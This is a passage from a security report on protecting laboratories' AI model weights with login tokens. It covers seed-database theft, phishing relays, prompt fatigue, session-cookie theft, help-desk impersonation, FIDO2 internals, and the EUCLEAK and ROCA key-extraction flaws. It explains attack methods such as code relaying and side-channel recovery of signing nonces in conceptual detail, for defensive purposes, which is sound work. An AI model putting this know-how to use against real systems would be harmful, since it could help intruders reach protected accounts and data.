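A customer can generate its own seeds and write them into blank tokens. The manufacturer then holds no copies of them, so a break-in there no longer exposes thousands of companies at once. SecurID did not allow this in the version that McLellan described, because the customer's server accepted only seeds with RSA's signature. The customer still has copies on the computer that programs the tokens, on the server and in the server's backups. It has to guard them better than the manufacturer would, since RSA lost its SecurID data even though Curry rated its security in 2011 at nine or perhaps ten out of ten.

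Encrypting the seeds under a key in a hardware security module protects every copy of the database, including the backups. How much it protects the running server depends on where the login codes are calculated. If the module decrypts each seed and passes it to the server, an intruder on the server can collect seeds from memory as people log in, and would have most of the staff's seeds after one busy morning. In a stricter design, the module computes the expected code and returns only a yes or no. The intruder then gets no seeds, although he could use the module to test guesses unless it limits failed attempts. He could also bypass the module by making the server report that he had passed.

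The module would also have helped RSA determine whether the intruders had the key to its encrypted seed data, which it couldn't establish for months. If the key had existed only inside the module, which never releases keys, RSA would have had good grounds in the first week to conclude that the intruders didn't have it.

Keeping serial numbers apart from names is cheaper but gives less protection. If the manufacturer doesn't record which customer or employee has which token, a thief can't look up his target. But he can still identify her seed from two observed codes, and the serial number is often printed on the token for anyone to read. A manufacturer could also store the seeds apart from their serial numbers. SecurID codes depend on both, so the thief would have to test every seed with every serial number, which is 1.6 × 10^15 pairs for 40 million tokens. Three observed codes would be enough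 to find the right pair, and 100 processor cores, each testing a billion pairs a second, would finish the search in under five hours.

Replacing the seeds makes the stolen ones useless, even if the thief has learned about their owners. This can take minutes with a phone app, provided the thief isn't watching the new enrolment, but with factory-programmed fobs the customer has to hand out new hardware. RSA didn't offer replacements generally until more than eleven weeks after it disclosed the theft, which was too late for Lockheed. Replacement also depends on noticing the theft. Rivner said that many companies hit by similar attacks discovered them months later or heard about them from the government.

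These measures all keep the basic design, in which the server can compute a user's code. Engineers can also change that design by splitting each seed between servers, or by using public-key tokens so that the server stores no secret.

### If the tokens guard model weights

If a laboratory gives code tokens to the 500 people who work with its weights and a thief copies the seed database, he needs to see each victim log in only once to work out which seed is theirs. With only 500 seeds, one observed code matches an average of 0.0005 wrong seeds. The same login may also give him the victim's password or PIN.

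Asking for another code after the login adds little protection against this thief, who can generate every code from the same stolen seed. The thief can also defeat a rule that two people must approve an export if both approvers' seeds were in the database. Anyone with those seeds and both passwords can give both approvals, so the laboratory would be relying on two passwords while believing it still had two factors and two people.

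Lockheed caught its intruder because he asked for things the real user didn't need. A thief impersonating a researcher who loads checkpoints every day would look much more normal. The laboratory could still watch how much data leaves and where it goes. It could also email users whenever someone logs in with their token, because they are the people most likely to know if the login wasn't theirs. This suggestion comes from Secureworks' follow-up advice, which Sophos now publishes.

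If the seeds are stolen from the manufacturer, the laboratory may learn of it only from a letter as vague as RSA's, and would have to decide what to do without knowing whether its own seeds were taken. Waiting for certainty is dangerous because a theft of the weights can't be undone. RSA took nearly three days to be sure that it had lost SecurID secrets, and a thief with a 100-megabit connection can copy two terabytes in less than two days. The laboratory should therefore decide in advance who can stop accepting codes for anything that gives access to the weights, and let that person do so on suspicion alone. Researchers would lose access to their checkpoints until new tokens arrived, and some of those shutdowns would be false alarms.

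## How do attackers get round a token without breaking it?

An attacker can get past a token without stealing its seed or private key if he tricks an employee into using it for him or finds a way to log in without it. These attacks can be cheap. RAND cites a phishing service that gets past ordinary multifactor authentication for a reported $400 a month. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that identity compromise, meaning stolen or misused logins, was behind 83 percent of the compromises it covered from the second half of 2025.

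### Relaying a code through a false page

On 20 July 2022, at least 76 employees of the internet company Cloudflare received text messages in under a minute. The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page, at a web address the attacker had registered less than 40 minutes earlier. Cloudflare (2022) found that the page sent each password to the attacker as soon as someone typed it, then asked for a time-based code. The attacker could enter the password on the real login page, collect the code from the victim and use it before it expired. This relay works because nothing ties a code to a website or the person who submits it.

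Three Cloudflare employees entered their passwords on a false page, but they had no codes to give away because Cloudflare had issued everyone a security key. A security key's signature covers the address of the site that requested it, so a signature made for a false page does not work on the real one. Cloudflare's logs showed login attempts that used the right passwords and failed at the security key.

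The same attackers targeted Twilio, which sells messaging services to other companies. Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) describes hundreds of text messages to current and former employees in mid-July. Some employees entered their credentials, and the attackers used them to open internal tools and read customer data. The breach affected 209 customers and 93 users of Authy, Twilio's app for one-time codes. Twilio later gave security keys to all its employees.

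The comparison between Twilio and Cloudflare has serious limits as a natural experiment. Twilio doesn't say what second factor its staff had, so the attackers may have relayed codes or may have found systems that needed only a password. Cloudflare also responded quickly. Staff began reporting the messages within about a minute, and the false page was offline 37 minutes after the first text. Cloudflare's account also serves as an advertisement for the security products it sells. Finally, only three passwords were stolen, and a defence that failed half the time would still stop all three attempts one time in eight.

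The attack on Cloudflare is better evidence than the one on Twilio. The attacker tried working Cloudflare passwords but failed at the hardware key check, the one step he couldn't relay. The Twilio breach mainly confirms that the same attacker could do real damage once he got in.

Google had compared second factors earlier and on a much larger scale. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) matched stolen passwords with Google's login records from early 2018 and counted how often attackers passed the extra check Google showed them.

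| Extra check | Bulk phishing stopped | Targeted attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% (± 1) | 76% (± 6) |
| Code from an authenticator app | 94% (± 7) | Too few cases |
| Approval prompt on a phone | 99% (± 1) | 90% (± 9) |
| Security key | 100% (± 28) | Two attacks, both stopped |

The 28-point margin of error for security keys implies a sample of only about a dozen phishing attempts. Thomas and Moscicki (2019) reported in *New research*, Google's own summary, that no one who used only security keys fell for targeted phishing during the investigation, but the study included just two targeted attacks on accounts with keys. Cloudflare wrote in 2022 that, like Google, it had seen no successful phishing since giving security keys to staff. The two companies' records cover many more logins than the study, although a company can count only the attacks it notices.

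The figures for codes reflect the attackers of 2018 and would probably be much lower today. The study counted an attack as stopped even if the attacker gave up or tried a different check, and phishers skipped 38 percent of the checks that asked for an app's code. Attackers can now buy relaying as a service. Okta, which sells login systems to companies, has traced one such service, VoidProxy, back to at least January 2025. It relays logins to Microsoft and Google accounts as they happen.

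Attackers now often add a phone call. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) described a group that combined calls with relayed logins, and SecurityWeek reports that the group targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and the UK. In November 2026 a similar campaign appeared under the name Inception. The callers posed as support staff and sent employees to copies of their company's login page. One page copied a less common login system that its target used, so Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters-linked crew resurfaces on new leak site* (2026) concludes that the callers check each company's setup before they call. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Inception Extortion Brand Tied to SSO Vishing Campaign* reports Okta's finding that the callers' software couldn't get past phishing-resistant login. Okta sells such logins, but its finding fits how security keys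 work and what happened at Cloudflare.

### Wearing a user down with prompts

Many companies send a prompt to an employee's phone instead of asking for a code, and she taps "Approve" to log in. An attacker with her password can trigger prompts repeatedly, perhaps in the middle of the night, until she approves one by mistake or to make them stop. This is called prompt fatigue. It doesn't work against a fob, which can't receive requests.

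The prompt shows that the phone's owner approved a login, but that login may have started on someone else's computer. In the Google study, targeted attackers passed about 10 percent of prompts. Successful attacks involved between one and nine challenges of various kinds. If each prompt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, nine prompts would give an attacker better than even odds:

1 − 0.9^9 ≈ 0.61

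Real prompts aren't independent, since a user who has refused several may become more suspicious or more tired. But the calculation shows why a server should limit prompts as strictly as it limits guesses at a code. A refused prompt, like a wrong code, should trigger an alert.

Number matching is a partial remedy. The login page displays a number, and the user has to choose or enter the same number on her phone. If she hasn't started a login, she has no number to enter, so she can't approve one by reflex. But an attacker who calls her can tell her the number. Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters flip the script on MFA in new data theft attacks* (2026) reports that Okta warned in January 2026 that callers could do this. The callers' software also let them change the fake page to match what they were saying.

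A security key solves the problem more fully. The user has to plug it into or hold it near the computer that is logging in, so a login attempt from a stranger's computer never reaches it.

### Stealing the session after login

Browsers usually keep the session credential in a small file called a cookie. The token proves possession only at login, so anyone who copies the cookie afterwards can use it from another computer.

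An attacker can copy the cookie with malware or collect it while relaying a login. Microsoft found the second method in attacks on its customers that began in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Fake passkey setup requests lead to Microsoft 365 account compromises*. Callers posing as IT staff told employees to update their passkeys, which are login keys stored on a phone or computer that work much like security keys. This was a pretext to get the employees to log in through a fake page with a weaker second factor, which let the attackers take the resulting session. The attackers then downloaded files for hours or days, sometimes at fewer than 1,000 an hour, which makes the theft harder to tell from ordinary work.

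Microsoft also found attackers using device codes, which let people log in on equipment without a convenient keyboard, such as a meeting-room screen. The equipment displays a code, and the user enters it on the real login page from her own computer. In the attack, the code comes from the attacker's program, so an employee who enters it logs that program in. A security key offers little protection because the page is genuine. Companies should block device-code logins wherever they don't need them.

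Software can hold credentials, often called access tokens, that let one program use another without anyone logging in. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* describes attackers using stolen tokens to bypass multifactor authentication and insert malicious code into automated software builds. A laboratory therefore needs to find and limit these credentials separately, even if every employee has a security key.

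A device-bound session makes a copied cookie much less useful. It works in four steps:

1. At login, the browser asks a security chip in the computer to create a private key and a public key. The private key stays in the chip.

2. The server stores the public key with the session and issues a cookie that lasts for, say, ten minutes.

3. When the cookie is about to expire, the server sends a random challenge, and the chip signs it.

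4. The server checks the signature and issues a new cookie.

A thief who copies a device-bound session cookie can use it for ten minutes at most, because he can't sign the next challenge without the key on the victim's chip. But if he relayed the original login, his own computer received the session and its chip can create the key, so the binding doesn't stop him. Device-bound sessions therefore need a phishing-resistant login as well.

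The server can also require the token again during a session. A stolen cookie then works only until the next check, but frequent checks annoy staff and may teach them to respond without thinking. Over a 100-megabit connection, a thief with a ten-minute cookie could copy about 7.5 gigabytes, a small part of a two-terabyte checkpoint, but could almost instantly copy the 32-byte key that decrypts it. For model weights, requiring the token for particular actions, such as releasing a key or starting an export, makes more sense than requiring it every few minutes. When a session ends, the server also has to stop any transfers still running.

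None of this protects a researcher whose computer has malware on it. The fake page in the 2022 campaign would have offered a remote-control program, AnyDesk, to anyone who got past the request for a code. No Cloudflare employee got that far, so the attack didn't test security keys against remote control. An intruder who controls the researcher's computer can use her browser while she is logged in. The chip keeps renewing the session because it is still on the right device. The intruder can also record the PIN for her security key as she types it.

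An attacker who controls an employee's computer can't copy the private key from her security key, and if the server requires a touch for every signature, he has to wait for her to touch the device. But he can send his own request when she already expects to touch it. Most security keys have no display, so she may think she is opening her email when she is approving the release of a checkpoint. A laboratory can reduce this risk by giving staff a separate computer for requests involving weights, with no email or general web access, and by having the second approver use a different machine.

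### Falling back to something weaker

In 2025 an attacker posing as a chief executive told employees, "Please sign in normally, do not use the Okta FastPass feature." FastPass is Okta's phishing-resistant login. Winterford (2025) explained in *Threat actors* that the attacker wanted them to use a method he could relay. The employees could use FastPass, but their accounts also accepted weaker methods.

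A login system is only as strong as the weakest method it accepts. In the Google study, asking where the user had last logged in stopped only 10 percent of phishing attacks. If an account accepted either that answer or a security key, an attacker would ignore the key. Google's system prevented this by choosing the strongest check that the account's owner should be able to pass. Someone who failed it couldn't switch to a weaker one.

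Removing weaker login methods locks some people out. Thomas and Moscicki reported that 38 percent of users in an experiment didn't have their phone with them when Google asked for it. Companies keep weaker methods for this reason, and a company that removes them has to offer users another way to regain access.

Some weaker methods remain only because nobody has turned them off. RAND gives the example of Citrix, where attackers guessed passwords through an old email protocol. A laboratory should list every way into the systems that lead to its weights, including old protocols and tools for engineers, and try to log in through each one without a security key. People with access to weights shouldn't be able to use text messages, codes or prompts, even if they ask to.

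### Who can enrol a new token?

A token shows that someone has the device enrolled for an account, but not that the right person enrolled it. An attacker who persuades a help desk to replace a researcher's token gets a working one of his own, however secure the original was.

In 2025 attackers got an account at the British retailer Co-op reset by impersonating an employee. Co-op's digital chief, Rob Elsey, told Parliament that they answered several security questions correctly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Inside the Scattered Spider Playbook*. Co-op noticed suspicious behaviour about an hour later. That is fast, but an intruder with a 10-gigabit connection could copy 4.5 terabytes in an hour, enough for a large model. The article links the attack to Scattered Spider, a hacking group that often targets help desks. Before the 2023 attack on the casino company MGM Resorts, the group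 reportedly found an employee on LinkedIn and phoned the help desk.

RAND warned in 2024 that alternative ways to log in are "often more neglected and less secure" than the main one. Its examples include procedures for people who have lost a security key, urgent access without the usual authorization, and administrators opening someone else's account. Finding a weak alternative takes an attacker time, but RAND expects using it to be fairly easy.

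Self-service recovery has the same weakness, even without a person to deceive. Okta points out that an attacker who starts a recovery can choose among the available methods and will always pick the easiest to phish. In *What Okta and Microsoft's Approaches Tell Us About the Future*, Painter (2026) argues that attackers turn to enrolment and recovery as logins get stronger. Painter runs a company with a commercial interest in identity checks, but the Co-op case supports the argument.

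#### The first key and the spare

Enrolment usually starts on an employee's first day. If a new researcher uses a temporary password to enrol her first security key, anyone who intercepts the password can enrol a key before she does. In a survey of 1,890 technology and security professionals by Okta and Yubico, which makes security keys, 52 percent said they had received a username and password when they started their job (Help Net Security, *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords*, 2026). The laboratory can avoid this risk by checking the researcher's identity in person, handing her the keys and enrolling them on the spot.

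After that, the server can require an existing key before it accepts a new one, so an intruder with only a stolen password or session can't add his own device. The rule works as long as the researcher still has a key, which is a good reason to give her two.

Suppose 500 people have two keys each and lose or break 5 percent of them a year, or 50 keys. The owner can almost always log in with the spare, cancel the lost key and enrol a replacement. If this takes a week, the chance that the spare also fails in that week is about 0.1 percent, so someone would lose both keys about once in 20 years. In practice it would happen more often, because people carry both keys in the same bag. Keeping the spare in an office safe reduces this risk. The spare should also have a PIN, and someone should check regularly that it is still there, since its owner could take months to notice a theft.

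#### When both keys are gone

If employees have spare tokens, full recoveries should be rare enough for the laboratory to handle each one slowly. Security questions are a poor way to check identity. The Co-op attackers answered them correctly, and in Google's study legitimate users trying to recover their accounts passed only 22 percent of security-question challenges. Calling the employee's registered phone number is better, but an attacker may have persuaded her mobile carrier to transfer the number to him.

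The safest way to replace an employee's keys is to have her come to an office. A member of staff compares her with the photograph on file, and her manager confirms her identity. A second person then approves the new keys, so that a caller can't succeed by pressuring one help-desk worker. An employee who is travelling can wait or visit another office. She may lose several days of work, which is reasonable for access to weights but probably too much for access to email.

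A laboratory can therefore restore the two kinds of access at different times. The new key might open her email immediately but give no access to weights for three days. During that time the laboratory can tell her and her manager about the change, using contact details that haven't changed recently. An email to her own account isn't enough. In one of the January 2026 attacks, the intruders enrolled a device and then deleted the message that reported it.

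After a break-in, changing the password doesn't remove a device the attacker has enrolled, and it may not end the attacker's session. Microsoft found one later login that used an authenticator app the attacker had apparently registered days earlier. It advises companies to end all sessions, remove unauthorized login methods and securely re-enrol the user.

Outside suppliers can also add devices to a user's account. The intruders at Twilio registered extra devices on the accounts of 93 users of its Authy app. A laboratory that relies on an outside company's login service should find out whether that company's support staff can enrol a token and, if possible, have that ability turned off.

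#### Emergency accounts

Companies often keep "break glass" accounts for when the login system fails and even people with working hardware keys can't get in to repair it. RAND's interviewees also described people in engineering and legal departments with special access to sensitive information, sometimes including all the relevant encryption keys. This access worried RAND because it bypasses many other defences and some of the people who have it know little about security.

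An emergency account for repairing the login system doesn't need permission to read or decrypt weights. It should have its own security keys, which the laboratory can keep in two safes that no single person can open. Every use should immediately alert people who can't use the account themselves. Staff should test it a few times a year, because if it doesn't work during a real failure, people under pressure may create a less secure way in and forget to remove it.

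## Which tokens leave nothing useful on the server to steal?

Security keys and smart cards use public-key signatures, so a server can check a login without storing the token's secret. A less common kind of code token does the same with a chain of hashes. If the tokens are well made and the cryptography is sound, a thief who copies the server's records gets nothing like the seeds stolen from RSA in 2011.

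### Enrolling a security key

Most security keys follow FIDO2, a pair of open standards. One covers the messages between the computer and the key. The other, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), covers the exchange between the browser and the server. W3C is the body that sets technical standards for the web. A researcher enrols a key with her laboratory in five steps:

1. The server sends her browser a random challenge, the site's domain name and a list of signature methods it accepts.

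2. The browser checks that the page she is on belongs to that domain, then passes the request to the security key.

3. She touches the key and, if the server requires it, enters a PIN.

4. The key creates a new private key and public key for this site and this account. It keeps the private key, together with the site's name, and returns the public key with an identifier called the credential ID.

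5. The server checks the reply and stores the public key and credential ID with her account.

The security key's manufacturer never has the user's private keys, so an attacker can't steal them from the manufacturer. The security key also makes a different key pair for every site, so a break-in at one site reveals nothing about the user's keys for another.

Some security keys have little memory, and W3C lets them store private keys elsewhere. The device encrypts each private key with its own secret and uses the result as the credential ID. The server stores this ID and sends it back at every login. A stolen database may therefore contain encrypted private keys, which are useless without the secret inside the device.

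### What the key signs at login

When the researcher logs in, the server sends a new challenge. The browser writes a short record containing the challenge and the page's address, hashes the record, and sends the hash and the site's name to the security key. The security key looks for a private key it made for that name, waits for a touch, and signs a message that is usually 69 bytes long. The values below come from a test login that W3C published for developers.

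| Part of the message | Length | Value in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the site's name | 32 bytes | Begins bf ab c3 74 |
| Flags | 1 byte | 19 |
| Signature counter | 4 bytes | 00 00 00 00 |
| Hash of the browser's record | 32 bytes | Computed from the challenge and page address |

The flags are eight yes-or-no values packed into one byte. Hexadecimal 19 is 00011001 in binary. The rightmost 1 means someone touched the device. The third digit from the right is 0, which means the device did not check a PIN or fingerprint. The fourth and fifth digits from the right are both 1, which means the private key can be copied to other devices and a copy exists. A laboratory guarding model weights should refuse this login even though the signature is valid.

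The challenge prevents an attacker from reusing a recorded signature. W3C recommends that each challenge contain at least 16 random bytes, which gives at least 2^128 possible values, so the signature will almost certainly never match a later challenge.

The security key checks the PIN itself and reports only the result, so the server has no PINs to steal either. A short PIN is enough. If the key locks after ten wrong entries, a thief has only a one in a thousand chance of guessing a random four-digit PIN. The key then provides both factors, so the laboratory doesn't need a password. But the server must require the PIN and confirm that the key reports a successful check. If the server accepts a touch alone, with no password, anyone who finds the key can log in.

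The signature counter is a useful alarm for copied keys, but it won't keep a thief out. It goes up with each login, and the server stores the last value. If a thief copies a key when its counter is at 40 and logs in with the copy, the copy sends 41. When the owner next logs in, her key also sends 41, and the server can detect the repeated value, but the thief has already been in. The server also can't tell which device is the copy, and many harmless faults look the same. Some security keys don't implement the counter and always send zero, as in the test.

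### Why a relayed login fails

An attacker with a phishing page can fetch a genuine challenge from the laboratory's server and pass it to a researcher, but can't get it signed. The browser lets a page request signatures only for its own domain, and the researcher's hardware key has no private key for the phishing domain. If a faulty hardware key signed anyway, the browser's record would contain the phishing page's address, which the W3C specification requires the server to check.

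This protection relies on the browser to give the security key the correct site name, so malware that controls the researcher's computer can defeat it by supplying a false one. If a laboratory registers its keys for its main domain, sites on its subdomains can also request signatures, and an attacker who takes over a forgotten test site there can relay those signatures to the login page. The laboratory can prevent this by registering keys for the exact host name of the login page and rejecting signatures made on any other page.

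### What a thief finds in the database

For security keys, the server stores usernames, public keys, credential IDs and counters. A thief who copies these records can't use them to sign a challenge, but he can see which accounts have no security key and will probably try those first.

An intruder who can change the records is more dangerous than one who can only read them, because he can replace the researcher's public key with his own. She would soon notice that her key had stopped working, but he could avoid this by adding his key beside hers. A laboratory that uses security keys can worry less about someone reading the database, but it still has to control who can write to it, log every change and tell the account's owner.

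### Smart cards

A PIV card, the smart card that US federal employees carry, is older than FIDO2 and also uses public-key cryptography. The card holds a private key and a certificate, signed by the employer, that links the matching public key to the employee's name. To log in, the employee inserts the card and enters a PIN, and the card signs data from the server. The server needs only the employer's public key to check the certificate, so it may not have to store anything about individual cards. When the card signs as part of setting up an encrypted connection, a relayed login fails because the signature is valid only for that connection. But a thief who steals the employer's signing key can issue himself a certificate in any employee's name, which makes that key as valuable as a seed database. FIDO2 has no equivalent key, because each server keeps its own list of public keys. Many YubiKeys,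 Yubico's security keys, can also act as PIV cards.

### One-time codes from a chain of hashes

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport proposed a way to check one-time codes without keeping a secret on the server. The token starts with a secret number and hashes it over and over, and the server stores only the final result. At each login, the token sends the number one step before the stored one, and the server hashes it once to check that the result matches.

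A small example shows how this works. In place of a real hash, square the number, divide by 2,021 and keep the remainder. If the secret is 123, the four-link chain is:

123 → 982 → 307 → 1283 → 995

The server stores 995. For the first login the token gives 1283. The server squares it, divides by 2,021 and gets a remainder of 995, so it accepts the code and stores 1283 instead. The next codes are 307, 982 and finally 123, after which the token needs a new chain. Anyone can square a code to get the previous one, but getting the next one means finding a number whose square leaves a given remainder. A thief could try all 2,021 possibilities here, but a real hash function has too many to try.

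In S/Key, an early system built on this idea, a code stayed valid until someone used it, so an attacker who tricked a user into revealing an unused code could wait for a convenient moment to log in. *T/Key* (Kogan, Manohar and Boneh, 2017) tied the chain to a clock, so that the token moves back one link every 30 seconds, whether or not anyone logs in. In the four-link example, the code would be 1283 in the first half-minute, 307 in the second and 982 in the third. If the researcher logs in during the first and third, the server has 1283 stored when it receives 982. Two steps have passed, so the server applies the function twice, gets 307 and then 1283, and accepts the code because the result matches the stored value.

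A chain that moves every 30 seconds has to be very long. Kogan and colleagues suggest two million links, which last 694 days. A long chain creates a new problem. If every link uses the same hash function, a thief who has the server's copy can work towards any of the two million values, and the chain becomes about two million times easier to break than a single hash. T/Key avoids this by mixing the time and a random value into each step, so that every link uses a different function. The paper proves that an attacker's chance of success is then at most

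(2T + 2k + 1) / 2^n

where T is the number of hashes he can compute, k the number of links and n the length of a code in bits. The proof treats the hash as a perfectly random function. To match a 128-bit key, the codes need only 130 bits.

But a 130-bit code is 40 decimal digits, too long for people to type at every login. A six-digit code works when the server limits guesses, but a thief who has copied the end of the chain can test guesses on his own computers without limit. The phone app that Kogan and colleagues built therefore shows the code as a QR code for the laptop's camera to read. They also suggest a USB token that types the code as a keyboard would. Setting up a chain took less than 15 seconds on a phone, and the user has to repeat it about every two years. A token could instead sign the time with a private key, but its codes would be 512 bits long.

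T/Key solves the problem of stolen seed databases, but according to the paper, an attacker can still relay a code before it expires. A laboratory would have good reason to choose T/Key only where staff can't connect a security key to the computer, or as protection in case someone breaks the cryptography behind security keys.

### Copying a key from its radio noise

In April 2024 Thomas Roche, of the security company NinjaLab, told Yubico about a flaw in its products that let an attacker extract private keys. The attack became known as EUCLEAK. The flaw was in software from the chip maker Infineon that Yubico's products used to make elliptic-curve signatures, the type FIDO2 relies on by default.

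Each of these signatures needs a new random number, k, which must stay secret. If d is the private key, z the hash of the signed message and n a public constant, the signature consists of two numbers, r and s, where

s = (z + r × d) / k (mod n)

"Mod n" means that only remainders after division by n count. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

d = (s × k − z) / r (mod n)

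Infineon's software leaked information about k through the chip's electromagnetic emissions. An attacker could place a probe near the chip, request signatures, record the emissions and work out k from the recordings. Attacks that measure a device while it works are called side-channel attacks.

Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rated the flaw as moderate, at 4.9 out of 10, because an attacker needs physical possession of the key, specialised equipment and knowledge of the target account. Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) confirms that the flaw affected more than one brand.

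| Device | Affected firmware |
|---|---|
| YubiKey 5 and Security Key Series | Before 5.7.0 |
| YubiKey Bio | Before 5.7.2 |
| YubiHSM 2, a small hardware security module | Before 2.4.0 |
| Swissbit iShield Key 1 | Before 3.35.0 |

Swissbit adds that the attack takes advanced skill in electrical engineering and cryptography. However, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes work by the security company NCC Group to reproduce it at someone's request.

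Yubico advises customers to keep hold of their keys and to cancel any that go missing. This is enough for most people, but it doesn't help if a spy takes a researcher's key from her desk over a weekend, copies it and puts it back. That defeats the main advantage of a physical factor, which is that the owner notices when it's gone. Copying the key is much harder if the account's settings require a PIN for every signature, because the attacker then needs the PIN before he can record anything. With looser settings, a username may be enough.

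Nobody can repair an affected YubiKey, because Yubico doesn't allow firmware updates. It argues that an update could introduce new flaws, and a key that accepts no updates also can't receive a malicious one. Owners of old keys therefore have to buy new ones, and the company did not offer a general replacement programme. At an assumed $50 per key, a laboratory with 500 people and two keys each would spend $50,000 to replace them all, which is far less than the cost of training a frontier model. A foreign intelligence agency could certainly carry out this attack.

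### When the public key is enough

An earlier Infineon flaw was worse in one respect, because the attacker didn't have to touch the device. Researchers at Masaryk University and their colleagues published it in 2017 as ROCA. RSA signatures, an older alternative to elliptic curves, depend on a private pair of large prime numbers. To save time, Infineon's software chose primes with a particular structure, which let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one. The researchers estimated that calculating a typical 2,048-bit private key would take at most about 140 years on one processor core, or less than two months on a thousand rented cores.

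ROCA affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards and the smart-card functions of the YubiKey 4. FIDO logins were unaffected because they used elliptic curves. A database of public keys from affected cards was nearly as useful to a thief as a database of seeds. Any flaw that makes private keys predictable would have the same effect, and nothing would look unusual to the user or on the server. Laboratories should therefore restrict access to their lists of public keys, even though the design doesn't require it. This is only a partial defence, because an attacker who records an elliptic-curve signature and the signed message can usually compute the public key.

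A dishonest or compromised manufacturer could introduce such a flaw on purpose. It keeps no private keys that could be stolen, but it writes the firmware and chooses the random number generator. If it could predict the generator's output, the resulting keys would still pass every ordinary test. Someone would have to change the product before it ships and keep the change hidden, whereas the 2011 thieves only had to copy RSA's files. This attack is therefore much harder, but customers have few defences against it.

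### Passkeys that live in a cloud account

The passkeys on phones and computers also use FIDO2. Many are synced, meaning that the phone's maker or a password manager copies the private key to the user's other devices through a cloud account. W3C calls these multi-device credentials. They remain available if the user loses a phone, and they resist phishing as effectively as a security key does.

However, a synced passkey doesn't prove that someone holds a particular object. An attacker who takes over the cloud account and gets through its recovery process could add his own device and receive the private keys. Providers usually encrypt the copies so that the account password alone isn't enough to read them, but the login's security still depends on a recovery process that the laboratory doesn't control. The attacker at Retool similarly got one-time-code seeds through an employee's Google account.

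A server can detect passkeys that can be copied by checking the flags in each signature. One flag shows whether the private key can be copied. The device sets this flag when it creates the key and can never change it. Another flag shows whether a copy exists now. A laboratory should reject any key that can be copied, even if nobody has copied it yet. But a program that imitates a security key can set the flags to any value, so the laboratory also needs evidence that the device is real.

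### What attestation can and can't show

Device attestation is a signed statement from the manufacturer about a newly created key. The manufacturer puts a separate attestation key into the device at the factory. When the researcher enrols, the device uses the attestation key to sign her new public key and a code for the device's make and model. The server checks this signature against the manufacturer's certificate and can refuse any key that isn't from a model the laboratory has approved, including any passkey stored only in software.

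An attestation does not show who is holding the device or whether it has a flaw. Before 2024, every affected YubiKey could produce a valid one. An attestation also doesn't prove that the public key came from the researcher's own device. W3C warns that an attacker who controls the connection during enrolment can substitute a public key from another device, even a genuine one of the same model. The attacker would then have to interfere with all the researcher's later logins, because her real key wouldn't work. Enrolling keys in person on a trusted computer avoids most of this risk.

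The attestation key can also leak. Devices of the same model often share one, so that websites can't use it to track individuals. Yubico acknowledged that an EUCLEAK attacker could extract it and build a fake YubiKey that passes the attestation check. Dismantling one device could therefore discredit the attestations of a whole batch. It would not expose the private keys on other people's devices, and the attacker would still have to get the fake key enrolled. W3C suggests that servers record which attestation certificate each key used, so that they can remove the affected keys if a manufacturer's certificates turn out to be compromised.

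### If the mathematics gives way

A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve signatures in most security keys. It could calculate any of these devices' private keys from the public key, which the ROCA researchers could do only for faulty devices. A copied FIDO2 database would then be enough to impersonate everyone in it.

Time-based codes and hash chains are safer against a quantum computer than today's security keys because they do not depend on elliptic curves. The best known quantum attack on them is a faster search, which would reduce the work of finding a 128-bit seed from about 2^128 steps to 2^64. With a 256-bit seed, the search would still take about 2^128 steps.

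Protecting logins against future code-breaking is less urgent than protecting encrypted files. A thief can store an encrypted file now and decrypt it once the encryption can be broken. Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are already doing this. A forged login signature works only while the server still accepts the key, so recorded logins are useless to a thief if the laboratory replaces its security keys before anyone can break them.

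#### The warnings of December 2026

The NSA's warning of 2 December 2026 about undisclosed discoveries by AI companies made it less certain how much time remains. The agency urged operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to move to its recommended standards faster, though it and two other US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that officials named neither the companies nor the discovery. Experts who had not seen the findings told the reporters that quantum computers might break 256-bit elliptic curves, the size most security keys use, within a few years, and that AI now seemed to be increasing the risk.

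Two days before the NSA's warning, the AI company Anthropic published results on lattice problems, the mathematics behind the main replacements for elliptic curves. Free Press Journal presents the warning as a response to these results, but a US official, the better source on this point, told the Hindustan Times that the warning concerned a different discovery.

Anthropic's results still matter for security keys because the leading replacement signature, ML-DSA, is based on lattices. The company said it was now somewhat less confident in this mathematics over the long run, though it had found no practical way to break it. Cryptographers who reviewed the work were less concerned. Noah Stephens-Davidowitz of Cornell said the attack would need far more computing power than is realistic, and Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said it didn't improve on known attacks against the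 adopted standards. Daniele Micciancio of the University of California, San Diego, pointed out that organisations that stopped migrating would be left with older methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break much more easily.

Security keys are still a better choice than code tokens despite these risks. Criminals already rent out services that relay codes, while nobody has publicly shown an attack that forges signatures from a sound security key without access to the device. But a laboratory should know which signature method each of its keys uses and be ready to replace all the keys at short notice.

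#### Post-quantum keys are still prototypes

The replacements are at an early stage. Google's *Toward Quantum Resilient Security Keys* (2023) announced the first FIDO2 firmware designed to resist quantum computers. The firmware combines an elliptic-curve signature with one from Dilithium, the scheme that became ML-DSA, and an attacker has to break both to forge the hybrid signature. After the December news this looks like a sensible precaution, since the hybrid stays secure if someone unexpectedly breaks the mathematics behind either one. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, another reviewer of Anthropic's results, also recommended hybrids.

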